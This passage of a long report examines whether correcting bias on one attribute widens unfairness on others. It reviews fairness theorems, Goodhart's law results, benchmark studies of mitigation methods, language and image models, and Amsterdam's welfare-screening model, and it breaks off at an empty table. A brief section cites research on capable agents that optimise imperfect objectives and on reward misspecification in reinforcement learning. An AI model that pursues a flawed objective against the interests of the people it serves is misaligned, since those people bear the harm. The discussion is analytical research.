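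Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. They also point out that nobody can demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. A complete measure is therefore impossible, and someone has to decide which subgroups to include.

Under some conditions, fairness on each attribute does limit unfairness between subgroups. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates. They prove that the worst unfairness between subgroups is at most the sum of the worst unfairness for each attribute if the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who receive the same decision.

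The gerrymandered system meets only half of that condition. Sex and race are independent in the population, but the system accepts only Black men and white women, so sex perfectly predicts race among the people accepted. This suggests checking whether the two attributes are also independent among accepted people. If they are independent in both groups, and acceptance rates are equal across each attribute separately, then every subgroup has the same acceptance rate.

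Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet their conditions by chance. They derive a looser bound that allows for some dependence, but in their tests it was often far above the true value. The simple sum did better. They trained a classifier to predict poverty from 1990 US census records and examined 12 sets of eight protected attributes, such as sex and whether a person spoke English at home. On average, the sum was reasonably close to the worst unfairness between subgroups, so audits of single attributes were informative on these data. Such audits would have been useless on the paper's synthetic data, where each subgroup had a random rate. With ten attributes, the high and low rates average out and each attribute looks almost perfectly fair.

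### Heavy tails

Other theorems concern how strictly one can select on an imperfect measure before selection stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and study what happens to G when only the candidates with the highest M are kept. For most of their results, they assume the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption.

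The implications depend partly on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

| Goal and error | Independent? | Average goal as selection gets stricter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Yes | Keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Bounded goal, exponential error | Yes | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
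| Bounded goal, power-law error (heavy-tailed) | Yes | Rises, then falls back to where it began | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Both normal, goal varies more than error | No | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small | No | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

Heavy-tailed error is harmful because it makes up most of an extreme score. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and a candidate scores 50, at least 49 of those points are error, so we can learn almost nothing about the goal from the score.

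El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that, with such errors, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. For a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%. Keeping the best of fifty models means selecting the top 2%, which would require a correlation of about 0.9998.

That warning probably doesn't carry over to most fairness gaps. A difference between two rates cannot exceed 100 points, and a bounded quantity cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes this point about language models that learn from human ratings. In the worst outcome in its theory, a measure rises without limit while the goal gets no better, which cannot happen if the measure is bounded. However, Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded quantity can still behave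 like a heavy-tailed one over the range it covers. A gap expressed as a ratio also has no upper limit, because the lower rate can be close to zero.

For fairness, the dependence between goal and error matters more than the tail. Displacement is itself a form of dependence, since the unmeasured gaps change when the measured one does. When goal and error are both normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal among selected candidates eventually changes in proportion to the selection threshold, at the rate:

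(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They assume that a is greater than b, which guarantees that the rate is positive. Without that assumption, the rate can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by 0.25 for every unit rise in the threshold, although neither tail is heavy. Suppose the goal in a fairness problem is to reduce the average of two gaps. Selecting for a small first gap raises the average if each one-point reduction in that gap tends to add more than a point to the other.

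In the last row of the table, a light error tail doesn't protect the goal either. The goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 when the tail's shape parameter is 3, and by 16 when it is 5.

A bounded goal does not rule out serious harm either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent whose true reward always lies between −1 and 1. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective does worse than one that acts at random. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes it useful again. But the conditions apply to an agent that can choose among a vast range of outcomes, nearly all much worse than the present. A model that adjusts a few cut-offs has far fewer options, so the theorem is weak evidence about displacement.

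### Pressure that stops

Optimising a bounded measure can still improve the goal at first and then harm it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents on imperfect rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they built the worlds and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a fairness correction would first help and then harm.

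The explanation is geometric. The agent's possible strategies form a shape with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the agent in the direction of the imperfect reward until it reaches a face, then along that face. If the new direction leads away from the true reward, further training does harm. The paper gives a rule for stopping before this happens.

The ways of sharing out 200 appointments also form a shape with flat faces, because the total is fixed and no group's rate can go below zero or above 100%. The goal can get worse even without a change of direction, because a gap that has closed can reopen in reverse. Suppose the clinic wants to keep the larger of its two gaps, by sex and by age, as small as possible, and it moves appointments one at a time from younger men to older women. The larger gap falls from 20 points to 5 after fifteen moves. It then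 grows to 10 by the twentieth move, when the gap by sex reaches zero and older patients have overtaken younger ones. To stop at the fifteenth move, the clinic has to track the gap by age as well as the gap by sex.

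## How often does this happen in prediction models?

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed count so far and is the source of the 57.5% that Paraschou and colleagues cite. The researchers tested eleven mitigation methods on five public datasets: census records (Adult), criminal defendants (COMPAS), credit card customers (Default) and two years of a US survey of medical care. The protected attributes are sex and age in the credit card data, and sex and race in the other four datasets.

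Correcting for each attribute in turn gives ten tasks. For each task the researchers trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and a small neural network. They measured three gaps on the attribute they had not corrected for:

- the gap in selection rates;
- the gap in true positive rates, meaning the share of people who merit a favourable decision and get one;
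- the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, called the equalised odds gap below.

A scenario is one combination of task, model and measure, so each method has 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 scenarios and the whole study has 1,320. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data. They counted a decrease in fairness whenever the average gap over the 20 runs was even slightly larger with the correction than without it.

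By this count, fairness on the other attribute fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. But a correction with no real effect on the other attribute would still change its average gap slightly, and would widen it about half the time. The 57.5% average is therefore only slightly higher than chance would give.

A second, more informative count includes only increases that are statistically significant and have a Cliff's delta of at least 0.428. Cliff's delta compares every run that used the correction with every run that did not, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the corrected run had the smaller gap from the share in which it had the larger gap. With 20 independent runs on each side, chance alone would produce an increase this large in about 1% of scenarios. Across the eleven methods, increases that met both criteria occurred in an average of 29.1% of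 scenarios.

| Method | How it works | Other gap wider | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic people to the training data | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Decides uncertain cases in favour of the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Optimises a fairness criterion during training | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalises the influence of the attribute during training | 70.8% | 45.0% |
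| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model to hide the attribute in its predictions | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Disparate impact remover | Adjusts feature values but keeps the ranking within each group | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| FairMask | Replaces the recorded attribute with a predicted one | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Reweighting | Gives training records different weights | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Changes some decisions, using calibrated scores | 37.5% | 4.2% |
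| MAAT | Combines a model built for accuracy with one built for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalised odds processing | Changes some decisions, using calculated probabilities | 22.5% | 3.3% |

The first five methods account for 343 of the 384 large increases. Reweighting and the disparate impact remover widened the other gap about half the time, as expected by chance, and had a large effect in only three and two of their 120 scenarios, respectively.

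A "large" effect here is one that is consistent across runs, whatever its size. If a gap of 2.0 points became 2.3 points in every run, Cliff's delta would have its highest possible value. The percentages therefore don't show how many people a correction would affect.

These figures also include cases that are not displacement, because cases were counted whether or not the targeted gap shrank. Some of the methods with the worst side effects may simply work badly. When the researchers set reject option classification to treat both attributes together, it reduced the largest gap between subgroups in only 6.7% of scenarios.

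### The size of the side effects

In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured how much the other gap changed, using the same five datasets, six kinds of model and seven methods. Two of the methods were versions of their own technique, correlation tuning. It changes the recorded attribute of some people in the training data, for example by relabelling some high-earning men as women, so that sex and income are less correlated. All other features stay the same.

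Both versions cut the targeted gap by 41% to 58% on average, depending on the measure, and changed the other gap by less than 1%. Three existing methods (LTDD, FairMask and MirrorFair) changed the other gap by less than 4%. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which both add synthetic records to the training data, increased the other gap by 38% to 111%.

These results are compatible with the earlier count. FairMask, which appears in both studies, had an average effect on the other gap of between −0.8% and +3.5%, yet in the earlier study it widened that gap in half of all scenarios. An average can be near zero even when a method widens the gap in many scenarios, because decreases in others cancel out the increases. A method with a near-zero average has no general tendency to widen the other gap, but it could still do so on the one dataset a developer uses.

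Percentage changes also depend on the size of the original gap. In Xiao and colleagues' logistic regression models, the original gap in selection rates by race was 4 points in each medical survey and 18 points in COMPAS, so doubling it would add 4 points in each survey and 18 in COMPAS. Fair-SMOTE narrowed the targeted gap in only 63.3% of scenarios, so some of its side effects came from corrections that had failed.

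Side effects were smaller in two sets of hospital records. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, predicted which of 10,673 addiction patients would fail to complete treatment and which of 9,349 intensive care patients with sepsis would die. They corrected logistic regression models for race or sex with three methods, including one of their own.

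On the addiction data, all six corrections narrowed the equalised odds gap for the targeted attribute, by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points, and widened it for the other attribute, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. For each point removed from the targeted gap, the other gap grew by between 0.06 and 0.7 points. For the smile detector in *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models*, it grew by 0.17 points. On the sepsis data, every method of correcting for sex widened the race gap by about one point.

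Changes this small may be noise. Only about 37 non-Caucasian patients in the addiction test set failed to complete treatment. If the model changes its prediction for one of them, that group's true positive rate moves by 2.7 points and the equalised odds gap moves by up to 1.4 points. None of the corrections for sex added as much as 1.4 points to the race gap. Averaging over five runs with different starting values removes only part of this noise. All six changes went in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but all six models learned from the same patients.

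### Which groups gain and lose

The 2025 zero-sum study by Chen and colleagues shows what happens to people who belong to one advantaged group and one disadvantaged group, though it did not measure side effects on uncorrected attributes. In the 12 tasks with two attributes, the researchers ranked the four subgroups by how often they had favourable outcomes in the training data. For each task, they tested seven methods that treat both attributes together, which gives 84 cases.

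| Group | Selection rate rose | No significant change | Selection rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 28 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 36 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 34 | 12 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 23 | 4 |

The most and least favoured groups followed the zero-sum pattern, but the result for the second group depended on the method. Adversarial debiasing lowered its selection rate in seven tasks and raised it in two, while equalised odds processing raised it in four and lowered it in one. If the second group is white women, for example, a correction meant to help both women and non-white people could leave white women better or worse off.

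One group's gains need not equal another's losses, because the models could select more people overall. MirrorFair, which the researchers consider the best existing method, raised the overall selection rate by an average of 6.4 points in these tasks. A lender with a fixed budget could not raise its approval rate this way.

### Why the rates differ

The choice of method makes a large difference, but the same method can also produce different results in different studies. In *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025) used eight real datasets, four of them medical, to test seven methods that adjust a finished model's predictions. Reject option classification had the most side effects, and had nearly the most in the 2023 study. It widened the equalised odds gap for other attributes in 36.1% of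 cases, compared with 85.0% of scenarios across all three measures in the earlier study. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the studies used different datasets and weighted their cases differently.

Equalised odds processing did well in both studies, and in the later one it generally improved fairness on the other attributes, possibly because it changes some decisions at random, which would reduce differences between all groups. That would also fit Dang and colleagues' finding that the method reduces predictive performance.

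A method can also have small side effects because it does very little. The researchers recommend calibrated equalised odds for some medical data, partly because it affects other attributes less. But averaged over all their real datasets, it left the targeted gap in true positive rates unchanged and widened the equalised odds gap.

The frequency of side effects also depends on the fairness measure. Reject option classification widened gaps in true positive rates for other attributes in only 11.1% of cases, less than a third of its rate for equalised odds. The researchers had set it to equalise true positive rates, which may have limited the harm on that measure even for groups it ignored. An audit of true positive rates alone would have missed most of the side effects.

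Both this study and the 2023 one link side effects to the correlation between attributes, which is positive if people in the advantaged group for one attribute tend to be in the advantaged group for the other. Chen and colleagues found that, across their ten tasks, a more positive correlation went with fewer side effects (a rank correlation of −0.64). The credit card data had the most negative correlation between attributes, at −0.069. There, the age gap widened in 84.1% of scenarios after a correction for sex, and the sex gap widened in 76.5% after a correction for age. In COMPAS, where the correlation was +0.068, the race gap widened in 40.9% of scenarios after a correction for sex, and the sex gap widened in 33.3% after a correction for race.

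This can't be the whole explanation. The correlations are all close to zero, and there are only five of them, one per dataset. The two medical surveys cover the same attributes and have almost the same correlation (−0.015 and −0.016), but the gap for the other attribute widened in 69% of scenarios in one survey and 50% in the second.

Dang and colleagues found more negative correlations and more side effects in medical datasets than in others. The link between the two was clearest for PSTA (rank correlation −0.71), a method that gives disadvantaged groups a lower cut-off so that the model detects the same share of their true cases as in the whole population. The link was weaker and not statistically significant for reject option classification and for GSTAR, which also sets separate cut-offs. The other four methods showed no significant link.

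An earlier study from the same group found more mixed results. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, tested five methods on four populations, ranging from 911 American teenagers to 461,033 adults in the UK Biobank. Fairness on other attributes often fell, but there was no uniform trend. Deleting the protected attribute from the data was the most likely to cause harm, and PSTA was among the safer methods. PSTA was among the three worst in the 2025 study, but that study compared it only with methods that adjust finished predictions.

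With flexible neural networks, the correction itself may also fail to carry over to new cases. Cherepanova and colleagues tried seven corrections on their chest X-ray model, and six widened the average sex gap in AUC on the test images. Only the penalty on unequal errors narrowed it, from 0.047 to 0.028, and this was the model in which the differences between age groups grew.

The sex gap on the training images averaged only 0.002 before correction, because the network fitted those images far better than new ones, so a penalty calculated on them had almost nothing to correct. The researchers also suggest that a very flexible model can change its decisions in complicated ways to satisfy one constraint, with unintended effects on groups nobody considered.

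The models in the zero-sum study fitted their training data less closely, with an average error of 9%, and the corrections had similar effects on training and test data. Rates measured on tabular census or credit data are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in image models.

### What public datasets can show

Public datasets are well suited to testing whether a method has side effects, because researchers can run a model with and without the correction on the same people, as the definition of displacement requires, and others can repeat the experiment. Xiao and colleagues' claim that the five datasets "comprehensively represent real-world scenarios" is hard to accept. Dang and colleagues warn that even their wider selection cannot capture every population, context and bias in healthcare.

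Several of the studies also use the same datasets. Adult and COMPAS appear in both studies by Chen and colleagues, the correlation-tuning study, and Dang and colleagues' 2025 comparison. Any agreement among these four studies may be due to the shared data.

The prediction tasks also don't match real decisions very well. The Adult data comes from the 1994 US census, and no institution decides who earns more than $50,000. Experiments on COMPAS data train new models on seven features of the defendants, rather than testing the COMPAS software that American courts use. A bank would know which outcome is favourable in the credit card data, but two studies disagree about it. Chen and colleagues' 2023 study lists defaulting on a payment as favourable, while Xiao and colleagues list not defaulting.

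Splitting the data randomly also makes the test population resemble the training population, whereas a deployed system is used on people who apply later. And most of these models have no fixed number of places to fill, unlike those used in hiring or organ allocation.

The 57.5% figure gives equal weight to eleven methods and ten tasks that researchers chose for a comparison, so it does not estimate how often displacement occurs in deployed systems. Developers who had seen the results would probably avoid the methods with the worst side effects, but those who had never measured the gap for the second attribute might use any of them.

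## Does it happen in language models?

The models in the last section make predictions about people, often to decide who gets something. A language model mostly produces text, so it has no selection rates to compare. Researchers instead measure bias using the probabilities it assigns to different sentences, or its answers to questions about people from different groups. Two recent studies used these measures to test whether reducing one kind of bias increases others.

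### Stereotype scores

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on StereoSet, a collection of short texts about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. If the opening is that a neighbour is Hispanic, the stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotyped one is that he went to college and teaches, and the unrelated one is about dogs' tails. The researchers calculated three scores:

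- Coherence (C) is the percentage of items in which the model gives at least one of the two related continuations a higher probability than the unrelated one.
- The stereotype score (S) is the percentage in which it gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. A score of 50 means no preference.
- The combined score is C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50, which reaches 100 only if the model is fully coherent and has no preference.

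The researchers applied four techniques to each model. Logit steering finds the direction in the model's internal activations that best captures the difference between phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and removes it from one layer. Activation patching does the same in the last five layers. Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype, with examples. BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights so that the model assigns equal probability to stereotypes and anti-stereotypes.

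The researchers tested every combination of ten models, four techniques and four targets, making 160 interventions. They scored each one on all four dimensions, for a total of 160 target evaluations and 480 off-target evaluations. The combined score improved significantly in 20.6% of the target evaluations and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the off-target ones. The paper does not name the significance test or report how often off-target scores improved significantly.

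A lower combined score doesn't have to mean more bias. In this invented example, the score falls by the same amount for two different reasons:

| | Coherence | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 90 | 60 | 72.0 |
| More stereotyped, equally coherent | 90 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| Less stereotyped, less coherent | 80 | 57 | 68.8 |

In the last row, the model is less biased but prefers the sentence about dogs more often. The 31.5% therefore includes both displaced bias and lost coherence. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and generally fell more in smaller models.

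The results for profession look more like general damage than displacement. The combined score for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points when profession was the target and by 3.20 when race was the target. If the corrections had moved bias from one dimension to another, the profession score should have done better when profession was the target.

Displacement also requires the targeted gap to shrink, and often it didn't. BiasEdit lowered the target's stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. In total, the score fell in 78 of the 160 runs. This count overstates how often the gap shrank, because it includes runs where the score fell below 50 and the model ended up preferring anti-stereotypes. BiasEdit's result may also be inflated, because the researchers trained it on StereoSet examples.

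Religion had the largest side effects, both good and bad. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in a way that overlaps heavily with other concepts, but they also point out that there are few religion examples. StereoSet has 976 usable items on race and only 78 on religion. If a model changes its preference on one religion item, the stereotype score moves by 1.3 points and, with coherence at 90, the combined score moves by 2.3.

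Some displacement probably did occur. A plot of the stereotype scores alone shows a dense cluster of interventions that reduced stereotyping for the target attribute and increased it elsewhere, although the paper doesn't report how many there were. The paper also acknowledges that StereoSet has been criticised for grammatical errors and for including "stereotypes" that may be harmless.

### Questions with no right answer

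Paraschou and colleagues used BBQ, a benchmark of about 58,500 multiple-choice questions covering nine attributes. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must pick the good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no relevant information, so the correct answer is "Not answerable". In the clear version, the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the correct answer is the man. Half of the questions for each attribute are ambiguous.

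The researchers trained three models on 3,847 of the gender questions using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. They then tested the models on the remaining gender questions and all the questions about other attributes.

Over both versions together, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three:

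| Physical appearance | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clear, before | Clear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. The contrast with the overall results comes from averaging. For example, Llama gained 20 points on one half of the physical appearance questions and lost 14 on the other, so its average rose by 3. Paraschou and colleagues describe the contrast as Simpson's paradox, but averaging is a simpler explanation.

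To check whether such changes could be chance, they used McNemar's test, which suits cases where the same questions are asked twice. It ignores every question that the model got right both times or wrong both times. If b questions changed from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If training had no real effect, b and c should be about equal and the statistic should be small. A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05, and one above 10.83 to p < 0.001. Llama answered 454 of the 788 ambiguous questions about physical appearance correctly before training and 341 afterwards, so c exceeded b by 113. Even if all 788 answers had changed between right and wrong, the statistic would be 113²/788, or about 16.

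The other two falls are less certain. The researchers compared nine untargeted attributes in three models (they counted questions about transgender people separately), giving 27 tests on ambiguous questions alone. A strict correction for that many tests would require p to be below about 0.002. The results for physical appearance meet that threshold in all three models, but Llama's results for sexual orientation (p = 0.003) and disability (p = 0.011) do not. BBQ also reuses the same story in several questions, so the answers aren't independent and the true p-values are probably higher.

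Formatting accounts for part of Mistral's fall in accuracy. Before training, 31 of its answers to the ambiguous physical appearance questions were in the wrong format, and the accuracy figures leave these out. Counting them as errors would reduce the fall from 11 points to about 8.

Lower accuracy also does not by itself show a gap between groups. When a model wrongly names someone in an ambiguous story, it can name either the person who fits the stereotype or the other person. Only a surplus of one kind of error over the other shows that the model treats the groups differently. Llama made 334 errors on these questions before training and 447 afterwards. Suppose 234 of the earlier errors followed the stereotype and 100 went against it, and the later errors split 268 to 179. The surplus would then have fallen from 134 to 89, so the model would have become less accurate but its errors would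 have been more evenly split. If all 113 extra errors had instead followed the stereotype, the surplus would have risen to 247, a clear case of displacement. Paraschou and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

The models may have become more willing to name someone. That would raise accuracy on clear questions, where the story supports an answer, and lower it on ambiguous ones, as happened with physical appearance. The researchers suspect that the original models were too cautious, because they did worse on many of the clear questions. But a general loss of caution can't explain everything, since accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose in all three models.

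A general instruction to avoid bias can have uneven effects too. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used a shorter version of BBQ to test a method in which Llama 3 8B reconsiders its answers. The paper's measure of how much bias carries over into the model's answers improved for physical appearance and nationality, stayed at the same level for age, religion and socio-economic status, and worsened for sexual orientation. The method had no target attribute, so this isn't displacement, but it is a reason to test each attribute separately.

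### Image generators

Researchers have studied side effects more systematically in models that generate images from text. In *BiasConnect*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for pictures of people in 26 occupations. They used an existing tool, ITI-GEN, to correct imbalances in eight characteristics one at a time, and a second model to classify the people in the pictures. In 29.4% of cases, correcting one imbalance made the pictures less balanced on another characteristic.

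Like the 57.5% figure for prediction models, the 29.4% figure includes any decline, however small, so chance alone could produce about 50%. It is therefore not evidence that corrections usually make results worse for other characteristics. Three of the eight characteristics were clothing, facial emotion and whether the person was indoors, so some of the declines have little to do with fairness between groups.

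BiasConnect, the tool that gives the paper its name, estimates these effects without correcting the model. To see how balancing gender would affect age among musicians, it requests equal numbers of male and female musicians and looks at their ages. It then calculates:

effect = distance from the ideal before − distance from the ideal after

The distance measures how far the mix of ages is from a chosen ideal, which in most experiments is an equal number in each category. A negative effect means balancing gender makes the ages less balanced. The group's follow-up, *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), compared these estimates with the results of actual corrections by ITI-GEN and found an average correlation of 0.65.

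The effects vary by occupation. When the researchers requested athletes of different ethnicities, the South Asian athletes were mostly men, so balancing ethnicity worsened the gender balance (an effect of −0.40). For librarians, varying the clothing also made the emotions more varied (+0.31), because informally dressed librarians tended to look happy and formally dressed ones serious.

Whether an effect is positive or negative can depend on which distribution is treated as ideal. In one test, the researchers changed the ideal from equal numbers to the mix of clothing in 48 photographs of real programmers, most of whom dressed informally. In one model, this changed the measured effect of varying clothing on the balance of clothing itself from +0.88 to −0.79, although the generated pictures were the same. The same could happen with age or ethnicity, where people disagree about whether a generator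 should reflect the workforce or show every group equally.

The estimates are also sensitive to mistakes by the model that classifies the pictures. When Shukla and colleagues changed 5% of its answers, the estimated effects shifted by 10% on average. They expect the model's real error rate to be below the 18% found in earlier work with the same model, and describe the model as near-perfect for gender but less reliable for some other characteristics.

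A correction can also worsen some disparities in the attribute it targets. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) took requests for videos of people at work and added instructions to avoid bias. The instructions weakened the association of some occupations with men and white people, but strengthened the association of nurses and elementary school teachers with women, and of two other occupations with Black people. An average over all occupations could show an improvement even though these four got worse.

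### Entangled concepts

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to entanglement. They argue that because people write about gender, race and religion together, a model learns overlapping representations of them, so changing one disturbs the others.

Simple geometry shows what this would involve. Let h be the model's internal activations for a piece of text, and let g and r be directions of length 1 that represent gender and religion. Logit steering replaces h with h − (h · g)g. The religion component then changes from h · r to:

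h · r − (h · g)(g · r)

If the two directions are at right angles, g · r is zero and the religion component stays the same. If they overlap, the component can shrink or grow. For example, if g · r is 0.5 and h · g is 2, removing the gender component changes a religion component of 1 to 0, and one of −1 to −2. We can therefore expect entanglement to cause side effects, but not necessarily harmful ones.

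Chand and colleagues calculated a direction for each kind of bias but did not report how much the directions overlap, so they inferred entanglement from the side effects it is meant to explain. A direct test would compare the overlap between each pair of directions with the size of the side effects. Removing a random direction would also help, because the change in scores would measure the general damage from altering the activations.

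Correcting bias can severely damage a model's general abilities. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B on a small set of BBQ questions. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 50.7% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Adding a sentence to the prompt asking for fair and unbiased answers instead lowered the score to 34.4%. When a correction does this much harm to unrelated abilities, worse results on a second kind of bias are weak evidence that the two kinds share a representation. The study also tested steering vectors, which are directions added to the model's activations. It used a separate vector for each attribute but left the effects of each vector on other attributes to future work.

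The best evidence for shared representations comes from a case where they helped. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) located neurons in Llama 3.2 3B that respond to questions about bias, and strengthened them to reduce stereotyping. The choice of attribute in the questions made little difference. On the test of gender stereotypes, the model scored 0.840 with neurons found through questions about gender, 0.855 with race and 0.835 with religion. The paper concludes that the neurons hold general knowledge about bias, which would explain why a correction for one attribute can carry over to others.

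A more conventional method also had helpful side effects. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make the same predictions when only the group named in a sentence changed. They used sentences about gender and race, but bias scores also improved for nationality, religion, physical appearance and socio-economic status. Overall, one of the models, BERT, preferred the stereotype in 60.5% of sentence pairs before this training and 51.9% after it, where 50% is ideal.

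This training may have fewer harmful side effects because it teaches the model to ignore which group a sentence mentions, which could apply to any group. Removing a gender direction doesn't train the model in how to treat other groups. None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same models and tests, so this is only a possible explanation for their different results.

### Larger and newer models

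The experiments on language models have used small and mostly old models. None has more than 8 billion parameters, and the newest of the three that Paraschou and colleagues tested dates from September 2024. There appears to be no published test of whether correcting bias on one attribute worsens bias on others in a leading language model from 2026.

These results may not carry over to larger models. Chand and colleagues found that coherence held up better in their larger models, so general damage may matter less as models grow. Siddique and colleagues cite research suggesting that models tend to become able to correct biased answers on request only at about 22 billion parameters, well above the size of any model here. A larger model might therefore apply an instruction about gender to other groups. But developers also train large models with preference methods similar to the one Paraschou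 and colleagues used, and a large model trained on gender questions may still fail to answer "Not answerable" when it should to a question about someone's appearance.

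## What happened when Amsterdam corrected its welfare screening model?

Amsterdam corrected a model called Smart Check and then, unlike in the experiments described so far, used it to screen real people applying for welfare. The model scored each application and flagged some for investigation.

An investigation can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed. More than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing the Smart Check model in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and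 save €2.4 million a year. People who are overpaid must repay the money, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's aim as preventing such debts rather than catching fraudsters.

The city also wanted to avoid another scandal. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants.

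### The model and its training data

Smart Check used 15 features of each application, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They knew the remaining features might still correlate with these characteristics. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which shows how much each feature adds to a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation.

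The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training records had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on such records will tend to overestimate risk in ordinary applications, so a cut-off that works on the training data may flag too many people in real use.

The labels were also unreliable. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that deciding what was worth investigating involved subjective judgement. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more than another, the model could learn the same bias. A researcher working at the city had already compared several fairness algorithms in a study completed in October 2020. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* reports her conclusions that these algorithms don't always work as promised, and that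 the loss of predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

### The first results

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share is also practical to measure, because it requires checking only the flagged applications.

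In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this "pre-pilot", people without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

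The caseworkers' decisions had different biases and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports judged that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were.

Lighthouse Reports gives four error measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model. Together they determine the full confusion matrix for each group, as a percentage of that group:

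| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
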